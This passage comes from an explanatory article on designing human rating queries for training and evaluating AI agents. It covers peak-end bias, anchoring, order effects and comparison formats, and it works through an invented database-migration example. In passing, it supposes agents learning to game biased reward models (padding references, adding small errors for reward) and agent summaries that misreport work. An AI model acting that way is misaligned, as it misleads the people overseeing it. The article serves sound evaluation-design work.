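Kahneman and colleagues describe a study of colonoscopies that is closer to the rater's task. Patients reported their pain every minute during procedures that lasted between 4 and 69 minutes. Afterwards, the doctor and nurse who were present estimated each patient's overall discomfort without seeing those reports. Their estimates depended mostly on the worst and final moments and were unrelated to how long the procedure took. So professionals who have watched the whole event can show the same pattern, though here they were judging suffering rather than the quality of someone's work.

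Cockburn and colleagues describe a 2006 study in which Zauberman and colleagues showed people a moving display of a job applicant's right and wrong answers to 30 test questions. Some applicants improved during the test and others got worse. Early answers had more influence when people reported how many were right, but later answers had more influence when they said how satisfied they were with the candidate.

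This suggests that a factual question may only move the bias from the end to the beginning, rather than remove it. Raters should judge each answer and let software count the correct ones, which it can do without bias.

None of these studies had people rate complete runs of an AI agent. Raters will probably give some moments more weight than others, but which moments count most, and by how much, could differ between kinds of run.

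### Interfaces and search sessions

Users who rate a chatbot after a conversation are judging their own experience, so research on ordinary software is more directly relevant. The effects there are weaker. In a 2015 experiment, Cockburn and colleagues had people set 25 sliders to exact values across five screens. The total work was always the same, but some series had an easy or hard screen at the end, some in the middle and some in both places. An easy series might have only two sliders on the second screen and three on the last. People's preferences followed the peak-end rule only when the peak and the ending were both easy or both hard. Changing just one had no significant effect.

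Gutwin and colleagues then tried computer games and found the predicted preference in one of eight comparisons. If there were no effect, eight independent tests at the usual 5% level would produce at least one significant result 34% of the time.

For the 2017 paper, Cockburn and colleagues used a drag-and-drop task in which the software either helped by snapping an object to its target or got in the way. In the first experiment, 46 people compared series that contained the same tasks in a different order. Of these people, 63% preferred the helpful tasks at the end rather than the start, and 63% preferred the annoying ones at the start, but neither result was statistically significant. A second experiment with 73 people made the good and bad moments more pronounced. Both good and bad endings clearly affected preference in that experiment, while beginnings had no effect.

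The researchers suspect that the effects are less dependable in software because dragging an object is never as unpleasant as cold water. Preferring a better ending isn't an obvious mistake when the total is the same, but the cold-water students accepted extra pain to get one.

There is some evidence of the same pattern in web search. *Session-level Normalization and Click-through Data Enhancement for Session-based Evaluation* (2024) cites user studies in which the most recent searches particularly influenced satisfaction with the whole session. In one comparison of formulas, those that gave recent searches more weight correlated best with users' satisfaction. But a search session often ends when the user finds the answer, so users may be right to give the last search extra weight.

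A thumbs-up at the end of a long conversation is ambiguous in the same way. It could mean that the whole conversation was helpful or that the last reply was.

### What a reward model learns from these ratings

Suppose two chatbots each help someone plan a trip in five replies, and each reply has a true value from 0 to 10. Chatbot A gives four good replies, then a poor one. Chatbot B gives four weak replies, then an excellent summary.

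| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Value of each reply | 6, 6, 6, 6, 2 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 7 |
| Sum | 26 | 19 |
| Average | 5.2 | 3.8 |
| Peak-end score | (6 + 2) / 2 = 4 | (7 + 7) / 2 = 7 |

Someone who adds or averages will prefer A, and someone who follows the peak-end rule will prefer B. If the peak is the worst reply instead of the best, the peak-end scores become 2 for A and 5 for B, so that person will still prefer B.

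The standard reward model assumes that raters add up the rewards from each step. If raters compare peak-end scores instead, and their choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, they will choose B 95% of the time. The model can match this only by giving B a total 3 points higher than A's. A's true total is 7 points higher than B's, so the model's estimate of the difference must be off by 10 points.

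When a model learns the value of each reply from ratings of whole trajectories, the raters' bias about endings may distort the values of other replies. Suppose the model starts from the true values, judges each reply by its content alone and fits the ratings with the smallest changes possible (by the sum of their squares). The value of a good reply then falls from 6 to 4.8, and the value of a weak one rises from 3 to 4.2. The two final replies change by only 0.3 each. Good and weak replies change most because there are four of each, so any change to their value counts four times in the total. Because the raters cared too much about endings, the model learns that good everyday work is hardly better than weak work.

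Other comparisons would correct some of this bias unless they share it. If the model can detect which reply is last, it may learn to reward good endings directly, and the chatbot will then learn to focus on closing summaries.

Comparing trajectories of different lengths causes another problem. Suppose a rater makes the cold-water mistake and prefers a run with errors worth −8, −8 and −4 to one with just the first two. The only difference is the third error, so an additive model has to give it a positive reward. An agent trained on that model would get more reward by adding a small error after two big ones. Similarly, if raters judge three steps of steady work and six steps to be equally good, the model can fit that judgment only by giving each step a value of zero. Clips of equal length, like those that Christiano and colleagues used, avoid both problems.

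### Models that weigh moments unequally

A reward model doesn't have to treat every moment alike. It can score a clip as

$$R = \sum_t w_t r_t$$

where $r_t$ is the reward for step $t$ and $w_t$ is the weight of that step in the rater's judgment. If the weights always sum to 1, the score is a weighted average, and a longer run no longer gets a higher score just for being longer.

An early example is the Preference Transformer, which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2023. It uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind most chatbots, to process the steps of a clip in order and give each one a reward that can depend on what came before. Another layer compares the steps and sets their weights. The model learns the rewards and weights together from ordinary comparisons. Kim and colleagues reported that it learned some simulated control tasks from human answers where earlier methods failed.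 But the same year, Hejna and Sadigh got competitive results with a simpler method without these weights, so the extra complexity doesn't always improve results.

Later methods have used similar weights to decide which moments should get credit for a good rating. In 2024, Verma and Metcalf estimated the importance of each moment from a network trained to predict what happens next. The same year, Chan and colleagues divided a language model's reward for a whole reply among the reply's words, according to the reward model's attention weight on each word.

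In the trip example, a weighted model could fit the raters' answers without distorting the value of any reply. For chatbot A, it would put half the weight on one of the good replies and half on the last, for a score of 4. For B, it would put all the weight on the last reply, for a score of 7. If the developer then trained the chatbot on the unweighted sum of the rewards, A would again score higher than B, 26 to 19.

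Leaving the weights out only helps if they represent a bias. If an agent's last step deletes the user's files, that step deserves far more weight than the ones before it. The developer can't fully tell from the ratings whether a weight is a bias, because a reward of 4 with a weight of 0.5 contributes as much as a reward of 8 with a weight of 0.25. A model that predicts raters more accurately also reproduces their biases more accurately, so the developer needs other evidence of what each moment was worth.

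### Splitting a run into parts

If raters put too much weight on the end of a run, one remedy is to divide the run into parts and ask them about each part. Together, the parts cover the whole run, unlike a sample of clips.

Dividing the trip conversations after the third reply shows how this can help, even when raters still apply the peak-end rule within each part. Chatbot A's parts score 6 and 4, and B's score 3 and 7. Multiplying each score by the number of replies in that part gives 3 × 6 + 2 × 4 = 26 for A and 3 × 3 + 2 × 7 = 23 for B, so A is now ahead. Longer parts need more weight because a simple average gives both chatbots 5.

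In 2000 and 2003, Ariely and Zauberman found that when people went through an experience in separate parts, their overall rating depended less on whether it had been getting better or worse. A designer should look for independent replications before relying on this. In 2021, Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson reported evidence of fraud in the data of a different paper that Ariely co-wrote. Ariely denies fabricating the data, and the report doesn't count against his studies with Zauberman.

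An earlier experiment by Fredrickson, described in the 1993 film paper, suggests why splitting might work. People talked with a new acquaintance for several hours and then gave their overall impression of the relationship. Those who thought they had finished relied heavily on how they had felt in the last conversation, but those who expected to continue another day did not. Raters who know that a part comes from the middle of a run might therefore pay less attention to how it ends.

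Dividing a run may remove context that raters need, so the best places to divide it are where one subtask ends and the next begins.

### Rating while watching

Raters can also score a run as it happens. In Fredrickson and Kahneman's second experiment, 96 students ranked the films at the end of the session, and half of them knew beforehand that they would have to. These students ranked the longer versions of unpleasant films about one place out of eight worse than the short ones. For the students who hadn't known and had to rely on memory, the difference was only half a place. Knowing the question in advance helped people take length into account, and telling them takes a designer no extra effort.

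Asking for scores along the way doesn't by itself improve the final judgment, though. The cold-water students who reported their discomfort on a dial throughout still chose the longer trial about as often as students without one. The developer should combine the individual scores by a fixed rule instead of asking for one overall rating afterwards. If raters must give an overall rating, they could first see their own scores as a bar chart on a fixed time axis, which led people to take length into account in Liersch and McKenzie's experiment.

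Scores given in the moment also have weaknesses. Viewers of the unpleasant films felt worse and worse, but when the researchers asked another 20 people about the content, they answered 83% of the time that it hadn't changed. Someone who watches a robot repeat the same movement for ten minutes may mark it down out of boredom. "Did this step work?" is therefore a safer question than "How do you feel about this?" Raters scoring live also can't take later events into account, so they should be able to change a score if an early step turns out to have caused an error.

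### Scoring separate criteria

A third remedy is to divide the judgment by quality instead of by time. *iOSWorld* (Jang, Woodside and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 133 tasks in a simulated iPhone, such as ordering a ride or finding a receipt. Each task has 4 to 13 criteria. Four people checked 128 runs between them, marking whether each criterion was met and whether the task as a whole succeeded. No two people checked the same run, so the researchers compared each person with an AI judge that had seen the complete run.

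Individual people's agreement with the judge ranged from kappas of 0.64 to 0.92 for whole tasks, but only from 0.67 to 0.72 for single criteria. Jang and colleagues take this as a sign that people judge criteria more consistently. The evidence is weak because each person judged at least 217 criteria but no more than 47 whole tasks, and figures based on fewer judgments vary more by chance. Overall agreement was higher for whole tasks (0.77) than for criteria (0.69), partly because chance agreement was greater on criteria.

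Criteria are more clearly useful for finding where people disagree. The person who agreed least with the judge about whole tasks agreed with it most about individual criteria. The researchers think the disagreements were over borderline runs that met most but not all of the criteria. A developer can resolve these disagreements by deciding which criteria are essential. Disagreement also varied by type of criterion. People and the judge never disagreed about whether the agent had tapped or selected the right thing, although there were only 27 such cases. They disagreed about 15% of the time on whether the agent had reported an answer correctly.

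Jang and colleagues also tried an AI judge that assessed one screenshot at a time and counted a criterion as met if any screenshot seemed to show it. This judge wrongly passed 188 criteria, compared with 79 for the judge given the whole run. This rule becomes more lenient as runs get longer. If each screenshot had an independent 1% chance of wrongly passing a criterion, a run of 50 screenshots would wrongly pass it 39% of the time. The same problem would arise if people rated a run in parts and the developer kept only the most favourable answer on each criterion.

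The developer also has to choose how to combine the criteria. In one run, an agent that was supposed to order a ride reported the fare and arrival time correctly but stopped before pressing the "Request" button. It met 80% of the criteria, but the user did not get a ride. Averaging the scores would give this agent almost as much credit as one that ordered the ride. It is better to require every essential criterion, such as a confirmed booking, and use the rest only to compare runs that pass.

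## Comparisons, ratings and the order of items

Raters who see a suitable clip in the right context can still give different answers depending on how the designer collects them. A score already on the screen can influence their judgment, and so can the clip they judged just before. Seeing two runs side by side instead of one at a time can reverse which run they prefer.

### Anchoring

*Anchoring* occurs when a number, label or example that people saw earlier pulls their later judgment towards it. In the best-known demonstration, Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, spun a wheel of fortune in front of people and asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than the number on the wheel. They then asked people to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who got a 10 and 45% among those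 who got a 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

People can also anchor on their own unfinished work. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product. The median answer was 2,250 for 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 for the same numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. The students had probably multiplied the first few numbers and guessed upwards from there. A rater who forms an opinion in the first minute of a long run and then revises it too little would make a similar mistake.

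Few findings in psychology have held up as well as anchoring. The first Many Labs project, from 2014, repeated four anchoring questions in 36 samples with thousands of people and found large effects for all four. Weber and Röseler (2025) call anchoring "very robust". Researchers debate the size of the effect more than its existence, and *Underpowered studies and exaggerated effects* (Li, Weigel and colleagues, 2025) re-evaluates that size.

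#### Does the judgment change, or only the number?

Psychologists have proposed several explanations for anchoring, which have different consequences for training data. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from the anchor and stop adjusting too soon. Another explanation is selective recall, in which considering the anchor brings to mind facts that fit it. For example, a rater who sees a 9 next to a chatbot's reply would think of the reply's strengths. Under either explanation, the anchor changes the rater's opinion of the reply.

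*Scale distortion* predicts that an earlier score changes the number a rater gives but not their opinion of the reply. After a 9, a score of 6 seems low, so the rater gives a 7 to a reply they would otherwise have given a 6.

Raising every score by a point doesn't change the order of the replies, so it doesn't introduce errors into a reward model trained on comparisons. But if seeing a high score makes a rater think better of one reply, that reply will also win comparisons it should lose. A developer can find out which is happening by showing raters a score for one reply and then asking them to choose between that reply and another.

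None of these explanations has done well in tests. If people adjust gradually, those with less time should stay closer to the anchor. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, 2025) tested this in four studies with 898 people. In one, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after seeing an anchor about double or half the true length. Their estimates averaged 1,567 km more after the high anchors than after the low ones, but a time limit made no significant difference. People with the limit did not report feeling more rushed, which weakens that result. However, there was also no difference in a study of 368 people where answering times were cut from 9.9 to 4.2 seconds.

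Röseler and colleagues consider selective recall refuted by other researchers. They still think some form of adjustment is the best candidate explanation, perhaps one in which people move back and forth. Scale distortion should last only until another number distorts the scale again. Bahník (2023) used this prediction to argue against scale distortion in *Anchoring without scale distortion*. A designer should therefore allow for the possibility that anchors change people's opinions as well as the numbers they give.

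One of the four studies suggests that anchoring may affect choices less than it affects estimates. Röseler and colleagues found no anchoring when people only had to say whether a grid contained more b's or d's. The study had just 60 participants, so it could have missed a moderate effect.

### Labels filled in by a machine

In labelling work, the anchor is often a suggested answer. To save time, developers have a program fill in the labels and ask people to correct them.

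Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, tested this with 360 sentences from essays by learners of English. Students marked each word's part of speech and its grammatical link to another word. For every sentence, one student worked from scratch and a second checked the result. Two others each corrected the output of a different parser, a program that does the same task automatically. The researchers then scored both parsers against each of the three sets of labels.

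| Labels used for scoring | Parser 1 | Parser 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Made from scratch | 82.3% | 82.1% |
| Corrected from parser 1's output | 89.2% | 84.9% |
| Corrected from parser 2's output | 84.4% | 87.9% |

(The scores are the percentage of words for which the parser gave the right link and the right type of link.)

The two parsers scored equally well against labels made from scratch, but each scored higher than the other against labels that started from its own output. The five students who did the labelling had two months of training and several months of experience, so expertise did not prevent this bias.

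To check whether the corrected labels were simply better, a fifth student ranked the versions of each sentence without knowing where they came from. Labels made from scratch ranked higher in 57 to 64% of disagreements. The figure was 74 to 85% when the label someone had approved came from only one parser, and 52 to 58% when both parsers had proposed it. Berzak and colleagues therefore suggest having people review the labels on which several parsers agree and do the rest from scratch.

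Suggestions can also make agreement look better than it is. Berzak and colleagues cite an older project in which people agreed on 92.8% of words when working from scratch and 96.5% when correcting a program's output. People may have made fewer slips when correcting, been influenced by the same suggestions, or both.

#### Suggestions from language models

The effect can be much larger when the right answer depends on interpretation. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had 410 people label quotations by theme. In the main experiment, five people labelled each of 200 quotations from conversations about COVID-19 in New York, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it. Some people saw themes suggested by GPT-4.

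| Measure | No suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's themes that at least three people chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's themes that all five people chose | 8% | 28–38% |
| GPT-4's accuracy by the resulting labels (F1) | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Seconds per quotation | 54 | 66–79 |

(F1 combines missed and wrongly added labels into one score, where 1 is perfect.)

If a developer used the assisted labels to evaluate GPT-4, the results would partly measure GPT-4's influence on the people checking it. The labels could also mislead about how common a theme is. The theme "basing decisions on data" was assigned to four quotations without suggestions and 19 with them. People who saw suggestions were no faster, although they also had to answer an extra question about how useful the suggestions were. They felt more confident, and those who knew that the suggestions came from an AI followed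 them about as often as those who didn't.

This experiment can't show that the assisted labels were worse, because many of the quotations have no single right answer. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) gave 2,784 people a task with definite right answers, which was to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. The researchers had planted errors in some of the figures, but presented all of them as an AI's answers.

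Half the participants had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected one. They rejected fewer figures, so they missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the other half, and this difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for other factors. An interface that makes one answer more work than another will therefore change how often people give it, even if the total number of mistakes stays similar.

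In one experiment, people who were favourable to AI missed more errors than sceptics did. Whether the AI's first three figures were all right or all wrong made no difference to later answers. Participants caught 82% of miscopied numbers but only 31% of errors that required understanding the reporting rules. Everyone saw the AI's suggestions, so the experiment doesn't show how many errors people would have made without them.

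Asking people to consider the opposite answer has had limited success. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people difficult questions that a version of GPT-4 answered correctly 75% of the time. Half of them read the model's arguments for both possible answers before discussing the question with it. They did better than the other half on the questions the model got wrong, but not overall.

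### The previous item and the rest of the session

Raters usually work through a long series of items, and each judgment can influence the next. In *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations* (2017), Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn analysed scores that people gave machine translations on a 100-point slider. At least 15 people scored each batch of 100 translations in the same order. Translations averaged 0.18 standard deviations lower after a low-scoring translation than after a high-scoring one.

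Averaging the scores of 15 people only reduced this difference to 0.12, because they had all seen the same translation just before. Part of the difference could be chance, since the comparison doesn't control for the quality of the translations. A second analysis that controlled for quality found a smaller pull, equivalent to a difference of about 0.07. This probably understates the effect, because the analysis measured quality by the average score, which contains the same bias. The pull was strongest in the first third of a batch and much weaker in the last third.

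Yes-or-no questions produced the opposite pattern. When people judged which of two events came first, they were less likely to repeat their previous answer. The fitted effect lowers the chance of a repeat from 50% to about 38% when both answers would otherwise be equally likely. Mathur and colleagues suggest that people may expect the answers to alternate, as gamblers do, or that each item may look different by contrast with the last.

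Contrast can also affect ratings. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reports that one rater noticed giving lower subjectivity scores to texts that came after several very subjective ones in a row. A designer therefore can't predict whether the previous item will raise or lower a rating, and can't safely correct for it with a fixed adjustment.

#### Drift over a session

Standards can also change gradually. In *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024) analysed labels from 908 people who each judged 50 tweets. The last tweet in a batch was 2.8 percentage points less likely than the first to be labelled "hateful" and 4.5 points less likely to be labelled "offensive". Fatigue or boredom could explain this, but the study can't separate them from other causes, such as growing used to the material.

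A drift of this size matters if the order of the replies depends on which system wrote them. Suppose a rater judges 25 replies from one chatbot and then 25 from another that is equally offensive. The second chatbot's replies come 25 places later on average, so it will appear about 2.3 percentage points less offensive.

The order of the questions had a larger effect in the same data. People who answered both questions on one screen called about 28% of tweets hateful at the start of a batch, compared with 35% among people who had already judged the whole batch for offensiveness. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) notes that questions about opinions are more sensitive to order and wording than questions about facts. This is another reason to ask raters whether a file exists instead of whether the agent did well.

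People's labels don't always drift over time. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two people labelled sentences that included 80 hidden repeats. One gave the same label the second time to 61 of the repeats, and the other to 67. Their changes of mind showed no clear trend. One person used the label "annoying" more often in a second batch on a different day (10.0% of one group of sentences, up from 5.6%), but the rate was steady within each batch. The sentences came in random order, so a shift like this affects all groups of sentences alike and distorts comparisons between them less than it distorts absolute rates.

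### What comparisons avoid

Ratings from different people are comparable only if they use the scale in the same way. Suppose one rater is two points more generous than another. The generous rater gives 7 to a clip that deserves 5, while the strict one gives 6 to a clip that deserves 6. A reward model trained on these scores learns to score the worse clip higher. If either rater had compared the two clips directly, the rater's generosity or strictness would have affected both equally.

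A developer can also subtract each rater's average score from that rater's scores, as Mathur and colleagues did with the translations. This works only if all raters see a similar mix of clips. A rater who saw mostly poor clips would look strict, and the correction would raise their scores too much.

Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons because they found it much easier for people to give consistent comparisons of clips than consistent scores, especially for the simulated robots. They based this more on experience than on measurement. They also tested both formats with synthetic labels, which removed human inconsistency. For the robots, reward models trained on comparisons worked much better than those trained on scores, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much. For Atari games, neither format was consistently better.

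Comparisons also have disadvantages. Someone has to watch two clips for every answer, and the number of possible pairs grows quickly. Twenty clips need 20 ratings but form 190 pairs, though a developer can usually manage with a fraction of them. Comparisons also don't show whether the behaviour in either clip is acceptable, since a rater who sees two agents delete a user's files still has to pick one as better.

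### Side by side or one at a time

Christopher Hsee showed that people's preferences can depend on whether they see the options together. In an example from 1996, people said how much they would pay for one or both of two second-hand music dictionaries.

| | Dictionary A | Dictionary B |
|---|---|---|
| Entries | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Condition | Like new | Torn cover, otherwise like new |
| Average price offered, seen alone | $24 | $20 |
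| Average price offered, seen together | $19 | $27 |

People who saw only one dictionary offered $4 more for A than for B, but people who saw both offered $8 more for B. Hsee argues that some qualities are hard to evaluate in isolation. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, so the number has little influence until they see a bigger one, whereas anyone can tell that a torn cover is a defect.

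Seeing both dictionaries probably led to a better decision, because the number of entries matters more than the cover to someone who uses a dictionary. Similarly, a rater who sees a single answer to a medical question may not notice that it omits a common cause until they read another answer that includes it.

But people who see options side by side also notice differences that would never matter to someone who sees only one. Hsee and Jiao Zhang later called this *distinction bias*. They asked people to imagine that a book of their poems had sold 0, 80, 160 or 240 copies. People who considered all four figures expected to be happier with each increase. Among those who considered only one figure, people given 80 copies expected to be much happier than people given none, but expected happiness differed little between 80, 160 and 240 copies.

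Chatbot users usually see only one reply. A rater comparing a reply that cites nine sources with one that cites twelve may choose the second for the extra three, although a user who saw only the first would not miss them. Training on many such choices could produce a chatbot that pads its replies with references. This is an inference from research on shoppers and imagined sales, and it depends on how often such small differences decide the comparison.

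Separate ratings can go wrong in the opposite direction. In another of Hsee's experiments, people who saw only a set of 24 intact pieces of crockery offered about $33 for it. Others saw only a larger set, with the same 24 pieces, seven more intact pieces and nine broken ones. They offered about $23, because the broken pieces made the set look defective. People who saw both sets offered slightly more for the larger one.

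The same effect could lower a coding agent's rating. Suppose one agent completes only the eight required tasks, while another completes the same eight, adds three useful extras and clearly marks two more as unfinished. The second agent may look careless when rated alone, but raters who see both agents' work can tell that it did everything the first one did. The lower rating would be fair, however, if the unfinished extras could break the program.

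#### Turns, conversations and sides

Work on evaluating chatbots also suggests that no format is best for everything. In 2022, Smith, Hsu and colleagues compared five methods, including ratings and comparisons of single replies and of whole conversations. They tested the methods on three pairs of chatbots that differed in size, training or reply length, to see which method detected each difference most easily.

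Comparing replies turn by turn tended to work well when one chatbot's replies clearly fitted the previous message better. Comparing whole conversations worked better for patterns that emerge over several turns, such as a habit of giving short answers. Rating each chatbot separately worked best when the two chatbots were similar but differed slightly in quality. These chatbots are now far out of date, so it makes sense to try more than one format on current systems.

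In the turn-by-turn comparison, the person talking to the chatbots chose one of two replies, and the conversation continued from the chosen reply. Each chatbot was therefore often continuing from the other's words. The method is unsuitable for checking whether a chatbot contradicts itself, because nobody sees a conversation in which all the chatbot's replies are its own.

An option's position can also affect people's choices. In a 1977 paper, Nisbett and Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, and nobody mentioned position as a reason. The researchers suspected that shoppers looked from left to right and held off deciding until they had seen the later pairs.

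AI judges have shown a strong preference for the first answer. In 2023 Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 judge pairs of answers in both orders. It gave the same verdict on only 65% of pairs and favoured whichever answer came first on 30%. These results don't show how much order affects people comparing replies from current chatbots. A developer can measure that by swapping the sides on which the replies appear.

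Even a small preference for one side matters if the same system always appears there. Suppose raters choose the reply on the left 55% of the time when both are equally good. If the new model is always on the left, the Bradley-Terry formula will overstate its advantage by ln(0.55/0.45), or 0.20. If sides are assigned at random, the preference helps each model equally often and becomes extra noise.

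### Setting up the queries

Comparisons suit deciding which of two runs is better, and ratings suit judging how good a single run is. The table applies this to some common purposes. It is based mostly on the studies above, which did not test these exact uses.

| What the developer wants to know | Format |
|---|---|
| Which reply to favour in training | Comparison, with "can't tell" allowed |
| Whether an agent is safe or accurate enough to release | Rating against a written standard |
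| How a user will react to a reply | Ratings from people who see only that reply |
| Whether one reply leaves out something important | Comparison, or a rating with a checklist |
| Whether a visible difference matters to users | Comparison by one group, separate ratings by another |

Having one group compare the replies and a different group rate them separately prevents people's first answer from anchoring their second. If the first group prefers one reply but the separate ratings are the same, the difference may be too small for users to notice. Separate ratings also vary because raters differ from one another, so the developer needs enough raters to rule out chance.

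**Random order.** Each rater should see the items in a different random order, with the sides of each pair also randomized. A single random order for everyone isn't enough, as the translation scores show. Those scores imply that the previous item typically shifts one person's score by about 0.07 standard deviations. With 15 raters and separate orders, the average would shift by only about 0.02. Some practice items at the start also help. *How Does Tweet Difficulty Affect Labeling Performance of Annotators?* (2018) found that people kept getting faster over roughly the first 25 tweets, which suggests they were still learning the task. The developer can discard the practice answers.

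Showing all raters the same examples of a 2, a 5 and an 8 helps them use the scale in the same way. But the examples also anchor raters' judgments, and will increase agreement even if the examples' scores are wrong. Several experts should therefore score them independently beforehand. The examples should cover the whole scale and differ in style, or raters may learn to associate high scores with a particular style, such as long replies with bullet points. They shouldn't all come from one of the systems under test, because its typical behaviour would become the standard for the others. Showing the same examples again after each break may limit drift between days.

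**Hidden labels.** Raters should answer before they see anyone else's label, including a machine's. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) showed people a language model's labels only after they had made their own initial judgments. People could still use the model's labels to find things they had missed, such as an Italian sentence that nobody had marked as being about vegetarian food. The developer should keep both the first answer and any revision, since only the first is independent. If the budget requires pre-filled labels, people should label a random sample from scratch so that the developer can measure how much the suggestions influenced the rest. The developer shouldn't evaluate a model on labels that people made by correcting its output.

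**Using different raters for different clips of one run** limits the effect of lingering first impressions like those in the classroom study. If six people each judge one of six clips, a misleading first impression affects one answer instead of all six.

Some evidence suggests that the order of remarks within a recording changes how people judge them. In *MuSE-ing on the Impact of Utterance Ordering On Crowdsourced Emotion Annotations* (2019), people rated the emotion in recorded remarks presented either in their original order or shuffled. The two sets of ratings differed significantly, and people agreed more about the shuffled remarks. Higher agreement doesn't make the shuffled ratings more accurate, because what a speaker said earlier can help explain a later remark. Raters who each judge one clip may therefore need the earlier part of the recording as context.

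## Testing a query design before using its labels

Most of the findings described so far come from studies of teachers, patients, shoppers or simple games, so a designer who follows them still has to check that a query works for a particular AI system. The designer can pilot the query on a small set of runs that experts have already judged carefully, then correct it before paying for thousands of labels.

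Survey researchers routinely test questionnaires like this. In *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) argue that collecting preferences is a kind of survey, because developers choose people, ask them questions and combine their answers. They argue that it is also a kind of content moderation, because the answers affect what a model will and won't say. They find current practice weak by the standards of survey research on validity, on defining whose views the raters represent, and on combining and interpreting answers. Their evidence is an analysis of current practice and a critical reading of OpenAI's public documents, which doesn't show that better surveys lead to better models. The experiments by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues support the comparison with surveys, because training and wording changed people's answers about the same game.

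Even a small pilot can find problems in a rating form. *STRIDE* (2026), a benchmark for how well a movement matches a written description, tested its form on 12 people. Being asked to mark each question as useful or useless confused them because all the questions seemed useful. The researchers made that part optional. People also struggled to choose between numeric ranges, even with hints such as "normal walking speed". After the researchers added pictures, raters finished faster. Designers can't easily look up such effects in advance. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls interface design "more of an art than a science" because researchers have hardly studied how small changes affect raters.

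### A coding agent with 200 steps

The following example is invented, including all its counts. A coding agent moves an online shop's customer records to a new database and then deletes the old copies. Each run takes 200 steps, and the developer has 100 runs. The plan is to show raters one clip of ten steps from each run and ask three questions:

- Is the agent's message to the user polite?
- Was the marked step sensible, given what the agent knew at the time?
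- Did the agent do the whole task safely, without losing or exposing customers' data?

Raters can answer "yes", "no" or "can't tell". Three people judge each clip, and the majority answer counts as the verdict.

### Building the reference set

Two experienced engineers first judge the same messages, steps and runs with the complete record, access to both databases and as much time as they need. They work separately and then settle their disagreements. At an hour per run, this takes 200 hours in total. A smaller set would take less time, but if one run in ten is unsafe, 30 runs would include only about three unsafe ones.

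Before their discussion, the engineers agree on 95 of the 100 messages, 86 of the steps and 97 of the runs. The developer should keep these figures. If two experts with all the information agree on only 86 steps, the developer can't reasonably expect people who see clips to match them on 95. If the experts agree much less than this, the question probably needs a clearer definition before anyone judges a clip.

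The experts can also be wrong together. In the first study in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, 12 people worked with an agent on everyday web tasks. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, and 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In another task, someone believed the agent had put three items in a shopping cart because a log listed three, but the cart contained two. In later studies, people who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process was "reasonable". Their idea of what counted as correct also changed while the agent worked.

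Reviewers don't always read everything they are given. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews in which 17 developers said they spot-checked agents' work rather than reviewing all of it, and a study in which four software engineers became less engaged as a task went on.

The engineers should therefore write down what counts as safe before they start, work in short sessions and check results directly where possible, for instance by counting the records in both databases. They shouldn't rely on the agent's summary, because if it is false and the clip raters read it too, the two groups will agree and both be wrong.

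The developer can estimate how many faults the engineers miss by planting some. Suppose the developer secretly adds 20 runs with known safety faults, and the engineers find 17, or 85%. They also judge 10 of the original 100 runs unsafe. If they miss real faults at the same rate, about 10 / 0.85, or 12, of the original runs are unsafe, including about two that they passed. If they had found only 10 of the planted faults, the developer would need to improve the reference set before using it to test anyone else.

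### Comparing clips with whole runs

Other raters then judge the clips without seeing the rest of the run or the engineers' verdicts. They should be the same kind of people as the later labellers, because a query that works for database engineers may fail for other people. The table compares their verdicts with the reference set.

| Question | Reference: yes / no | Clip verdict matches | Clip verdict differs | "Can't tell" |
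|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite message | 85 / 15 | 94 | 4 | 2 |
| Sensible step | 70 / 30 | 58 | 18 | 24 |
| Safe run | 90 / 10 | 87 | 9 | 4 |

The politeness question needs no change so far, since the raters spotted 13 of the 15 impolite messages. The raters need more context to answer the question about steps.

The raters matched 87 verdicts on safety, nearly as good a result as on politeness, but approving every run without looking would have matched 90. Of the ten unsafe runs, the raters recognised one, approved eight and couldn't judge the other. They missed most of them because a run can become unsafe at a single step, and a random clip of ten steps out of 200 has only a 5% chance of including that step. The developer should always check the "yes" and "no" cases separately, especially when one of them is rare.

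The clip raters agreed most about safety. Any two of them gave the same answer for 95% of runs, compared with 93% for politeness and 74% for steps. This is partly because they nearly always answered "yes", and kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be only about 0.35. But even with a kappa close to 1, the raters could all share the same error, as with OpenAI's robot hand.

In general, agreement limits how valid a judgment can be without guaranteeing any validity. If $r_{xx}$ is the reliability of a set of ratings, their correlation with any outside standard can't, apart from chance, exceed

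$$r_{\max} = \sqrt{r_{xx}}$$

Ratings with a reliability of 0.81 could correlate with the truth at up to 0.90, or not at all. Low agreement is a good reason to reject a query, but agreement alone isn't enough to accept one.

### Adding context

Next, the developer gives new raters the same clips with more context and counts how many verdicts change. New raters are necessary because people who have already answered may anchor on their first answer. But some verdicts will change because different people are judging, so another new group should judge the clips without the added context for comparison.

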